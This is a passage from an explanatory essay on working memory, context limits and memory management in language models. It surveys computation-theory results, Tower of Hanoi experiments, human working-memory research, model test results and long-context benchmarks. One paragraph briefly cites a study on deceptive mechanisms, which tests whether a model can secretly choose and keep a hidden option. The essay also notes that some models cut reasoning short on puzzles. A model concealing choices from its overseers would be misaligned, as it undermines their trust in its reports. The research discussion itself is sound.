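That conclusion has limits. Most questions on an intelligence test take a few minutes at most and don't depend on earlier ones, so a normal score can't show how someone would cope with a month-long project. H.M. had also learned normally for 27 years before the operation. The comparison with a language model is apt because it too learns a great deal before its weights are fixed, but neither case shows that intelligence could develop without long-term learning. H.M. also kept some of his ability to learn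 long-term. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* notes that he could still acquire motor skills and gradually learned the layout of his house.

*Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes one patient who was studying for a PhD when an illness damaged his hippocampi. He had a verbal IQ of 116, and his language, perception and executive functions were normal, but his memory problems forced him to give up the degree.

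General intelligence doesn't seem to require continued long-term learning if it means the reasoning ability that IQ tests measure. It does if it means matching a well-educated adult across the full range of cognitive tasks, because those tasks include finishing a PhD and getting better at a job. A machine might manage them by taking notes instead of changing its weights, but the notes would have to be very good, because a PhD student could presumably take notes too and would still need long-term learning.

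## What computation theory says about limited memory

Whether a machine ever has to discard information or retrieve it is partly a mathematical question. Computation theory can establish which tasks a kind of machine could do with perfectly chosen weights. Its results cover inputs of every length, so they bear on the strongest version of the claim, that nothing could be generally intelligent without an explicit ability to manage working memory.

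### Answering at once and reasoning in writing

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out one after another, and a longer input doesn't raise that limit. Theorists have proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of simple counting gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

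Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a long list of swaps. A person can follow the ball by remembering one cup number and updating it. If a widely held conjecture is right, no family of circuits in the class TC⁰ can do this for lists of every length. The same limit applies to transformers whose numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This implies only that each such model fails at some length, so a large one might still manage hundreds of swaps.

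The model can get round this limit by writing down the ball's position after each swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power such intermediate steps add for an input of n tokens.

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no concrete example known to benefit |
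| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including following the ball |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The gains in the last two rows depend on small changes to the standard design and on an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best matches. But the general pattern doesn't depend on any single proof. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, finds that essentially all known results for transformers without written reasoning place them inside TC⁰. With unlimited written reasoning, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

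So a transformer needs somewhere to put intermediate results, but in these proofs it only adds to its context and never chooses what to keep or delete. With unlimited context and time, it could compute anything a computer can. This is a counterexample to the strongest reading of the claim that general intelligence needs explicit memory management, unless general intelligence involves something no computer can do.

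### Time, space and PENCIL

Theorists measure time by the number of steps a machine takes and space by the most memory it uses at once. Adding up a million numbers takes about a million steps, but the machine has to keep only the running total. A transformer that only appends to its context keeps every step, so the context grows with time even when the task needs little space.

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, gave a transformer a way to erase. The model learns to write three markers: one opens a piece of work, one separates the working from the answer, and one closes the piece. When the closing marker appears, the software applies a rule:

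earlier context + working + answer → earlier context + answer

For example, when the shop agent finished with its theory about the cache, the software would delete the 200,000 tokens of intermediate work and keep only the finding. Pieces can also contain smaller pieces, the way one function in a program can call another.

Yang and colleagues proved that for any Turing machine there is a transformer of fixed size that can reproduce its results this way. If the machine takes T steps and uses S cells of memory, the transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to T, but its context never grows beyond a length proportional to S. Without erasing, the context would have to grow in proportion to T.

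The proof depends on when the model erases text. If it summarised after every token, the context would stay short, but the work would grow by a factor of about S. The model therefore waits until the text is about twice as long as the part it needs to keep. If that part takes 1,000 tokens, the model adds 1,000 tokens of new work, writes a 1,000-token summary and deletes the 2,000 tokens before it. The context peaks at about 3,000 tokens, and the summaries only double the number of tokens written.

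For some problems, erasing reduces the memory needed exponentially. If the context can grow only polynomially, a model that keeps everything can solve exactly the problems that take polynomial time, while a model that erases can solve every problem that takes polynomial space. Theorists widely believe the second class is larger. But the extra problems could still take exponential time, so they may be impractical to solve even if they fit in memory.

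The PENCIL proof also uses idealised attention and exact position numbers, which need more digits as the context grows. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, proved a similar result for ordinary attention and low precision, but their model has to become slightly deeper and wider as the task needs more space.

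### Small models that erase

Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers on logic puzzles. In satisfiability problems, the model has to decide whether any assignment of true and false values meets a list of conditions. It tries one value for a variable, follows the consequences and then tries the other. Once a branch fails, the model needs to remember only that it failed. In Einstein's puzzle, the model has to work out who owns the fish from clues about five houses.

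| Puzzle | Longest text, keeping everything | Longest text, erasing | Accuracy, keeping everything | Accuracy, erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens | 50% | 100% |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens | 25% | 97% |

The design of the accuracy comparison favours erasing, because every model had a window of 2,048 tokens and the full reasoning didn't fit. Yang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on smaller logic problems, with unlimited windows. Both methods could in principle reach perfect accuracy there, but the model that erased needed less computation to learn.

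Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiments are more informative about scaling. They trained transformers to imitate a program that fills in a cell, searches ahead and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. A six-layer model learned this well when it wrote a summary after every 512 tokens of work. A model of the same size that erased nothing did badly when its training included puzzles of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed the problem, so at that length a larger model did not need to erase its work.

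With erasing, though, a twelve-layer model trained on Sudoku puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took one to nine million tokens each. Sudoku suits this method because the search never has to keep much in memory at once, however long it runs.

In both studies, the researchers' programs determined what to keep, and the models learned to imitate those programs. Ordinary reasoning has no such program, so Microsoft's MEMENTO used a language model to write its summaries.

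### When the model has to fetch something back

Erasing isn't enough if the task needs more information at once than the window can hold. Suppose a model reads a text of one million tokens, summarises it in 1,000 tokens, and then has to tell whether a second text is identical. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000,000 possible texts but only 10^5,000 possible summaries. Many different texts must share a summary, and the model can't tell them apart from the summary alone, however well it summarises. If it can reopen the first text, it can compare the two a page at a time.

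Cui, Wei and He (2026) show in *Position* that a system with a fixed model and window, which reads its input once and summarises whenever the window fills up, can do no more than a machine with a fixed number of internal states. This doesn't contradict the PENCIL theorem, which applies when the context can grow with the space a problem needs. Cui and colleagues also show that the same model becomes more powerful if the harness keeps a queue of tokens outside the window, and more powerful still if it can read and write an unlimited memory.

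Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved the case of unlimited memory for an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. The system repeats four steps:

1. The software fetches the next prompt from memory.
2. It fills in any stored values that the prompt refers to.
3. The model writes what to store and which prompt comes next.
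4. A simple pattern matcher copies these into memory.

Schuurmans used this loop to imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program if its memory starts with the right contents. The machine has 15 states and two symbols, which makes 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol it reads, so only 29 prompts are needed. Schuurmans gave the model all 29 with random variation switched off, and it answered each one correctly. Every step of every program uses one of these prompts, so the correct answers completed the proof.

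The result is impressive but provides little evidence about managing memory. Schuurmans's prompts determined what the model stored and fetched, and a table with 29 entries could have replaced the model. The method also didn't work with every language model, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later removed the need for a separate memory. Its system can add two tokens to the end of a text each time the window moves forward by one. This lets the text grow far beyond the window, so the unread part still serves as external memory.

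### The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third. The player can move only the top disk of a stack and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. At about ten tokens per move, the full list is roughly 10 million tokens, about ten times what a million-token context window holds.

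Choosing the next move requires very little of that history. With 20 disks, every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk one peg to the right, or back to the first peg if it is on the third. Every even-numbered move is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The player needs to remember only which peg each of the 20 disks is on and how many moves have been made.

Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so writing n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, or 5 × 10¹³ for 10 million tokens. A window of 100,000 tokens limits each new token to 100,000 comparisons.

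| | Keep everything | Use a 100,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between tokens | About 5 × 10¹³ | At most 10¹² |
| Largest KV cache | 10 million tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Times the system must pass on the disks' positions | 0 | About 100 |

Attention therefore takes at least fifty times less computation with the shorter window. The total saving is proportionally smaller, because the rest of the network uses the same computation per token either way. Passing on the positions adds almost no computation because they take so few tokens, but an error in them would carry over to every later window.

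### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Language models in early 2025 failed at much smaller versions of this puzzle. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and giving the models an algorithm to follow didn't help. The models also started to reason less near the point of collapse, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

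Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had confused the length of an answer with the difficulty of the reasoning. At ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, over the limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. The Apple team had also included river-crossing puzzles with no solution, a flaw that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out.

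Lawsen is right about the longest Hanoi lists and the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed both from a revised version. But output limits don't explain the failures at eight disks, where the whole solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early to save space. But stopping early doesn't explain illegal moves, and the revised paper reports that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

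The context window still had room, so capacity wasn't the problem either. The required answer listed only moves, so a model that hadn't also written down the disks' positions had to work them out from earlier moves. This may have contributed to the failures, but the Apple tests didn't isolate its effect.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. Each call gave the model only the strategy, the current positions and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. The system repeated the call for each step until one answer led by three votes, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted.

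The voting mattered as much as the short context. If each step had a one in 1,000 chance of error, a run of a million steps would almost certainly fail. A lead of three votes reduces the chance of error to about one in a billion per step, or one in 1,000 for the whole puzzle, if errors are independent. They weren't entirely independent, and one difficult step took 18 rounds. This is strong evidence that a long task doesn't need a long context or a very capable model if someone has already worked out what each step requires. Here the researchers worked that out, and the harness managed the memory.

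### Leaving the memory to a program

A model can also avoid listing the moves by writing a program. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to estimate their accuracy precisely. The full list of moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

The usual program moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others on top of it. It moves each smaller stack the same way. With 20 disks, the computer tracks at most about 20 unfinished stages and clears each one when it is done, much as PENCIL does. Because the computer does this, the model doesn't have to track any disks.

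Shojaee and colleagues didn't let the models use programs because they wanted to test whether the models could carry out the steps themselves. This restriction is reasonable for measuring how well a model manipulates information, but it would be strange for an agent at work. Allowing programs makes the universality theorems much less informative about the model because, as Cui and colleagues point out, a system that can run Python can compute anything computable, whatever model it contains.

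But a program helps only if someone knows the rule in advance, and the shop agent has no such rule for choosing log entries.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems suggest that a system needs to manage its memory if its work outgrows its window. It then has to discard information or move it elsewhere. If the task needs more information at once than the window can hold, the system also has to fetch information from outside the window. Erasing reduces the space and computation that a long task needs, and an unlimited external memory removes the limit of a finite window.

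A transformer can do everything a Turing machine can, with a similar amount of memory, without a special part for deciding what to delete. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves this for a transformer with a sliding window, which always drops the oldest token. The model has to write out whatever it still needs again before the window drops it. This can be slow, because each step of the original computation may require rewriting the whole memory.

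The theorems don't explain how a model would learn what to keep in memory. Brösamle and Eckstein note that even when some setting of a transformer's weights would solve a task, training may not find it. The mathematics would be the same whether an engineer wrote the rule for what to keep, a model learned it, or the architecture included a mechanism for it.

The proofs also start from an exact description of what the computation will need later. For a Turing machine, this is the tape's contents, the head's position and the current state. For the Tower of Hanoi, it is 20 peg labels and a counter. While the shop agent is still looking for the fault, nobody can list exactly what it will need later.

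## What working memory tests show in people and in models

The theorems cover what is possible in principle, so tests are needed to see what people and existing models actually do. Psychologists have tested working memory for decades, partly because the scores predict how well a person reasons. Researchers now give many of the same tests to language models.

### Working memory and intelligence in people

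People who do well on working memory tests tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and estimated an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence. Kane, Hambrick and Conway (2005), in *Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence Are Strongly Related Constructs*, argued that the link was stronger. They reanalysed 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72 between what several memory tests had in common and what several reasoning tests had in common. This method reduces the influence of any one test's quirks. Squaring the correlations shows that the two measures share roughly a quarter of their variation by the first estimate and half by the second.

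The psychologist Randall Engle argued in *Working Memory Capacity as Executive Attention* (2002) that working memory tests predict intelligence because they measure control of attention, the ability to keep a goal or a fact active despite distraction, and that the number of items a person can store matters much less. Conway, Cowan and Bunting (2001) asked people to repeat a message playing in one ear and ignore another in the other ear. When the ignored message contained the listener's name, 65% of people with low working memory scores noticed it, compared with 20% of people with high scores. But control of attention is probably only part of the explanation, since Unsworth, Fukuda and colleagues (2014) found that storage capacity and retrieval from long-term memory also accounted for part of the link with fluid intelligence.

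If a better working memory made people reason better, training it should help. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications and found that training improved people's scores on other working memory tests. But when the control group had also done some kind of activity, there was no convincing improvement in nonverbal reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. Studies with larger gains in working memory didn't show larger gains in these abilities either. Memory scores can therefore rise without any gain in intelligence. This doesn't prove that working memory has no effect on reasoning, because the training may have taught people tricks for memory tests without changing the underlying ability.

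Brain damage can separate storage from reasoning more clearly. In 1969, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., a patient who had injured the left side of his brain in a motorcycle accident. He could usually repeat no more than two spoken digits, yet he scored normally on nonverbal intelligence tests and could still learn new material. He had lost most of his short-term memory for speech, but he remembered digits better when he saw them, and his control of attention seemed intact. His case is good evidence that reasoning can survive the loss of one short-term store, but it doesn't show that anyone can reason without working memory.

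### From people to machines

The correlation between working memory and reasoning in people describes differences between brains with the same basic design, so it can't establish what a different design needs. The correlation could also have a common cause. If good control of attention improves both memory scores and reasoning, extra storage alone would do little for people or machines.

Human working memory capacity also varies very little, so one more chunk might make a real difference to a person. We can't infer from this how much difference it makes to expand a model's context window from 100,000 tokens to a million.

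The human findings suggest that, if models resemble people, models with high working memory scores should also do well on tests of the other executive functions.

### Fifty digits forward and fifteen backward

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, tested this on six open models from 2024, two sizes from each of three families. They used thirty versions of the instructions, because small changes in wording can affect a model's score.

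People can typically repeat about seven digits in order and five in reverse. The models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, but their accuracy at reversing only 15 ranged from 0% to 83%. Transformers are very good at copying text from their input, but reversing a list also requires reordering it. The models scored between 66% and 99% on tests that required them to remember a number while checking a sum, or a word while judging whether a sentence made sense. People score around 50% on these tests.

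The table also includes a card-sorting test and 2-back, in which the model decides whether each letter matches the one two places earlier.

| Model | 50 digits forward | 15 digits backward | 2-back | Card sorting, human-style instructions | Card sorting, with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 99% | 21% | 75% | 12% | 34% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 59% | 72% | 31% | 41% |
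| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100% | 18% | 68% | 31% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 100% | 83% | 82% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 100% | 0% | 89% | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 100% | 51% | 74% | 32% | 48% |
| People, approximately | 0% | 0% | 91% | 77% | Not tested |

Across the six models, the correlation between parameter count and average span score was 0.82. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to very strong. Most of the difference between small and large models came from reversing digits. Every model was close to perfect on forward span, so it can't explain the correlation.

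In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the model has to sort cards by colour, shape or number of items. It isn't told which rule applies, only whether each choice was right, and after 10 to 15 cards the rule changes without warning. Healthy adults usually get 70 to 80% right. Five of the six models scored between 30% and 32%, about what they would get by picking one of the three rules at random for each card. People often keep sorting by the old rule after it has changed. The models rarely did this, because they hadn't settled on a rule.

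The strategy prompt was an instruction to keep a rule after a correct answer, change it after a wrong one, and ignore all but the latest messages. It helped most of the six models, and adding clear headings raised the largest Qwen2 model's score to 52%, the highest of any. All the feedback was still in the context, but the models didn't use it well. Their accuracy also fell as the conversation got longer.

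In the flanker task, the model has to respond to the middle letter of a string such as "BBCBB" and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for a different response, models got 40 to 60% right, compared with 93 to 96% for people. Written reasoning almost solved this problem. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved from 47% to 91% when it could reason first, though it used hundreds of tokens to identify the middle letter. Reasoning helped much less with card sorting, where the best reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, reached 53% and models often failed to finish within 30,000 tokens.

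The human pattern didn't appear in these models, which had very high memory scores but did badly on tests of attention and rule-switching. This is good evidence that a language model can do well on memory tests without doing well on the others. It is much weaker evidence about the limits of language models in general, because the study tested only six models, and all six were well behind the frontier by the time it came out.

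### The n-back test

The n-back test is the most common working memory test for models. In a 2-back test with the letters K, R, T, K, the final K matches the letter three places back, not two, so the correct answer is "no match". Psychologists call this kind of near miss a lure.

A language model still has access to all the earlier letters, yet it makes many of the same mistakes as people. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and scored them by d′, which measures how well a model's responses separate matches from non-matches. Zero means chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 for 1-back to 0.52 for 6-back. Size helped much more on 1-back than on 6-back, and the largest model's score fell from 4.28 to 1.15. In 2-back, models typically reported a match for 79% of neighbouring lures but only 4%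 of other non-matching letters.

Models might answer incorrectly because their attention lands on the wrong letter, or because it lands on the right one but the other letters interfere with the decision. When models missed a true match, Gong found that their most important attention heads had looked elsewhere only 7 to 16% of the time. Even when a model got the answer wrong, a simple classifier could determine from its activations whether the matching letter was in the correct position, so the model had computed the necessary information but failed to use it.

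To test this further, the study altered the models as they ran. Sharpening their attention raised d′ by a median of only 0.05, while removing half of the information that identified the distractor letters raised it by 0.60. With the second change, the largest model did better on 3-back than it normally did on 2-back. This is strong evidence that interference causes many of the errors, but the method isn't a practical fix because the experimenter has to know which letter is the right one.

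Transformers with only two layers scored between 4.5 and 7.8 at every distance after training on the n-back task, provided they had a suitable way to represent position. The architecture can therefore do the task, but ordinary training on text hadn't taught the language models to do it well. This fits the view that managing memory is a learned skill, although a network trained only on n-back hasn't learned to manage memory in general.

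*M3Eval* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on video. It showed them a series of short clips and asked whether the last one had the same type of scene or action as a clip several places earlier. GPT-5.4 did best of the models but was still far behind people. People got worse as the distance between the two clips grew, while the models stayed level or improved. But when the series contained more irrelevant clips, the models' accuracy fell sharply and people's fell only a little.

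The models could apparently access the older clip but couldn't ignore the irrelevant ones. Poor vision may explain part of their low overall score, since a model can't match two scenes if it misidentifies one, but it doesn't easily explain why extra clips made such a difference.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) found a similar weakness in text. The models it tested had to report the latest value of something that had changed repeatedly, and their accuracy fell steadily as older values accumulated. This happened in models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. The shop agent faces the same problem when its context contains several old versions of the payment function.

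### A number that nobody has written down

All these tests leave the relevant information in the context, so a model can look back at it, whereas a person in an n-back test has to remember the letters after they disappear from the screen. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests therefore measure how well a model uses its context, and that a proper test should require the model to hold something that was never in the context.

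In the simplest test, the researchers tell a model to think of a number from one to ten and keep it secret. They then ask whether the number is one, in 200 separate copies of the conversation, and do the same for every other number. If the model had chosen a number each time and answered honestly, the shares of "yes" answers for the ten numbers would add up to one.

The total was exactly zero for seven of the seventeen models, because they never output "yes" for any number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to one, with 1.085, but that seems to have been luck, since its total was 2.18 when the range was one to three and 0.005 when it was one to forty. Larger models didn't consistently do better. The models output "yes" most often for seven.

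In this test, the researchers themselves wrote the message in which the assistant said it had thought of a number, so every copy of the model began with identical text. The KV cache depends only on the text and the weights, so it could not hold a random choice that differed from copy to copy.

A model could still have passed by choosing the same number every time. For example, if it always settled on seven after reading the instructions, it could say yes to seven and no to every other number. The cache can hold information that the text doesn't state, as Microsoft's MEMENTO experiment showed with hidden passcodes. So the test did reveal something about these models, but less than the study's title suggests.

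*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tests whether a model can make a secret choice separately from whether it can keep one. When researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten options, its later answers were spread across all ten. When they put a specific secret choice in its context, the model kept to it, giving that option a probability of about 99.9%.

The other two tests in the 2025 study are harder to interpret. In one, GPT-4o had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing the object's size, weight and other properties with those of familiar things. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, and still did so in 158 when every question stated what the object was. Forgetting the object can therefore account for only a small part of the contradictions.

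In the remaining test, models had to think of four numbers and follow instructions to copy, move and remove them, which always leaves two identical numbers. The best model without written reasoning succeeded 26% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, succeeded every time. But DeepSeek-R1 didn't need to keep any numbers in mind, since it could choose four at the end and work through all the instructions then.

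### Giving the model somewhere to keep a secret

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that a chat model needs private memory for games like Hangman. If the visible letters fit both "jazz" and "fuzz" and the player guesses A, the right answer depends on which word is the secret. A model that sees only the public conversation has the same information in both cases, so it can't give the right answer for both.

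This shows that public text alone can't preserve a freely chosen secret. A model that always picks the same word after the same opening could still stay consistent by working out "jazz" again at every turn, but the tested models didn't manage this either. After four turns of Hangman, the researchers asked each model for its word, then asked separate copies about that word and other words that fitted. Models passed if they confirmed only the word they had revealed.

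| Model | Public conversation only | Keeps all its hidden reasoning | Decides when to update private notes | Must update private notes every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 2% | 94% | 50% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 12% | 82% | 72% | 98% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 4% | 94% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 12% | 98% | 78% | 100% |

The table gives the results for notes that the model rewrites in full. Keeping all the reasoning also worked, but it took about ten times as many tokens. Four existing memory systems did little better than no memory in Hangman, because they were built to retrieve facts from a conversation and the secret word had never been in it.

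Private notes were less reliable in a second game, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The larger GPT-OSS model passed 96% of the time when it had to update its notes at every turn, but the smaller Qwen3 model passed only 18%. Qwen3 often revealed the illness in the conversation.

At least one commercial product still had this problem in late 2026. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice on 26 November. The assistant was supposed to choose a five-digit number and tell the player how many digits of each guess were correct. It contradicted itself in every game, between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, only 73685 was consistent with its first six answers, but when the player guessed that number, the assistant said that only two digits were correct.

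Five games on one account are a small sample, and a voice assistant may not behave like the strongest text models. A perfect reasoner could also have avoided contradictions without choosing a number, by making sure that at least one possible number still fitted all its answers. This requires checking every new answer against all the earlier ones, which is much harder than remembering five digits. Kocakir and Ugurdag calculate that even a host that does this correctly on 95% of turns would contradict itself in 12% of games.

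Some newer systems keep hidden reasoning between turns, so a model could write its secret there. In those systems, the harness already provides the missing storage, and the model only has to use it. These games therefore support giving models private notes more strongly than they support changing the transformer.

### Thinking without written steps

Models can use some information without writing it down. Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude that correspond to words the model is using in its reasoning but hasn't written. These patterns emerged during training without anyone designing them. The Decoder describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" while Claude was working out how many legs an animal had. Claude's answer changed from eight to six.

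Claude used an unstated concept to work something out, and changing the concept changed the result. This is strong evidence that models have some internal working memory. However, the concept came from the question, whereas a model asked to keep a secret number has to choose the number itself and hold it for several turns. Models also seem worse at deliberately controlling their internal concepts than at using them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models could change their internal activity when told to think about a concept, but that their wider ability to monitor their own states was highly unreliable. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, were generally the best at it.

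Combining facts without writing out any steps is also difficult for smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with short passages about people's birth years. For example, a passage might state that Ann was born in 1970 and that Ben was born in the same year as Ann, and the model would have to answer directly with Ben's birth year. With two other pairs of people in the passage, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

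Even models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text couldn't reliably beat guessing on the two-step questions, though they were almost perfect when the passage stated the year directly. The largest models showed early signs of the two-step ability, but most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The ability might become much stronger in frontier models, which are far larger. Most models can also avoid the problem by writing "Ben was born in the same year as Ann" before they answer.

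### Which parts improve with size

These tests can't show whether storage improves as models grow, because even the smallest models in the 2024 group could repeat 50 digits.

Manipulation improves most clearly with model size. In all three model families that de Langis and colleagues tested, the larger model was better at reversing digits, by 38 to 65 percentage points. Only the largest models tested began to solve the silent two-step problem. But writing out the steps also helps with manipulation, so a small model that does this can often do better than a larger one that answers at once.

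The results for control are mixed. Larger models were worse at 2-back in two of the three families, and size made almost no difference to card sorting with human-style instructions, except in Gemma. When the instructions included a strategy, the larger model did better in every family, by 7, 9 and 22 points, though only the 22-point difference is clearly more than chance. Larger models may get better at following a good strategy for using their memory before they get any better at coming up with one.

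The Hangman results support the same conclusion. When models had to decide when to update their notes, the larger model in each family did much better than the smaller one. But both larger models scored more than 20 points higher when the harness made them update their notes every turn.

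## Whether better models use long contexts reliably

In the n-back and video tests, models could access old information but had trouble ignoring what surrounded it. Context rot may have a similar cause. Amodei suspected that it came from training on short contexts instead, which companies could fix. Context rot has almost disappeared on tests of finding a passage. Models have also improved at combining information from across a long context, but much less evenly.

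### Early studies of context rot

In the 2023 study *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and up to 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was tenth. The model scored 56% with no passages, so giving it the answer in the middle of the context did not improve its score.

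Chroma, a company that makes a search database for AI systems, popularised the name "context rot" in 2025 with a study of 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The study kept the tasks equally simple and only made the input longer. The models became less reliable as the input grew, even when they only had to copy a row of repeated words containing one different word. Passages that resembled the answer but were wrong reduced reliability further. Chroma sells a way to avoid long contexts, so it had an interest in this result, but the scores of models with million-token windows in early 2026 supported it.

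### Finding one passage among eight

Those scores come from MRCR, or multi-round coreference resolution, a test that Google introduced and OpenAI extended. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical. Suppose the user asks for a poem about tapirs, a poem about otters, a news article about tapirs, and then two more poems about tapirs. The model might then be asked to reproduce the second poem about tapirs, a sample request given in LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*. Searching for the word "tapirs" would turn up four texts, so the model also has to rule out the article and count the poems in order. In the eight-needle version, the conversation contains eight answers to the same request. OpenAI scores how closely the model's text matches the original, so a partly correct copy earns partial credit.

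| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | Near one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not listed | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not listed | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not listed | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

The first three rows come from the survey *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026), and the last two from OpenAI. OpenAI's figures near one million tokens cover conversations of 512,000 tokens or more. The survey's two figures near that length are for the full million, which is somewhat harder. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* gives 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 76%.

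Context rot can go unnoticed when a model's context window is short. GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect on such tests, scoring 98.2% on conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but *Long Context Benchmarks* points out that its window ended at 256,000. The decline beyond that point became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million. In March 2026, a model could clearly advertise a million-token window without being able to use all of it.

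By September the difference had mostly disappeared for this task. In about six months, OpenAI's best score in the longest range rose from 36.6% to 96.3%. Willison said that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts. That seems right for finding a passage that the user can describe exactly, and it is a success for the scaling view.

It is harder to say how widely the success extends. OpenAI wrote this version of the test and reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. It gives no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models. Google's main table for Gemini 4 also omits MRCR, and the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes no long-context tests. OpenAI doesn't explain what improved the score. It can generate as many conversations like these as it wants, so it may have trained on similar ones at full length. That would support Amodei's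 explanation, but we still wouldn't know how well the ability carries over to less orderly material.

### Counting and tracing across a long context

The shop agent's tasks can require it to manipulate information as well as retrieve it. If the owner asks how many of last month's double charges followed a network timeout, the agent has to find every charge, identify the duplicates, look up what happened just before each one and count those that followed a timeout. It seldom needs to copy out a text that someone has described to it.

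GraphWalks tests one form of it. The context holds a long list of one-way links between labelled points, and in the most common version the model has to list the points a given number of steps from a starting point. For example, if the links are A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E and D to F, the points two steps from A are D and E. The model can't look for the links from B and C until it has found the links from A, so each search depends on the one before.

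The score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of the listed points that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct points that the model listed:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

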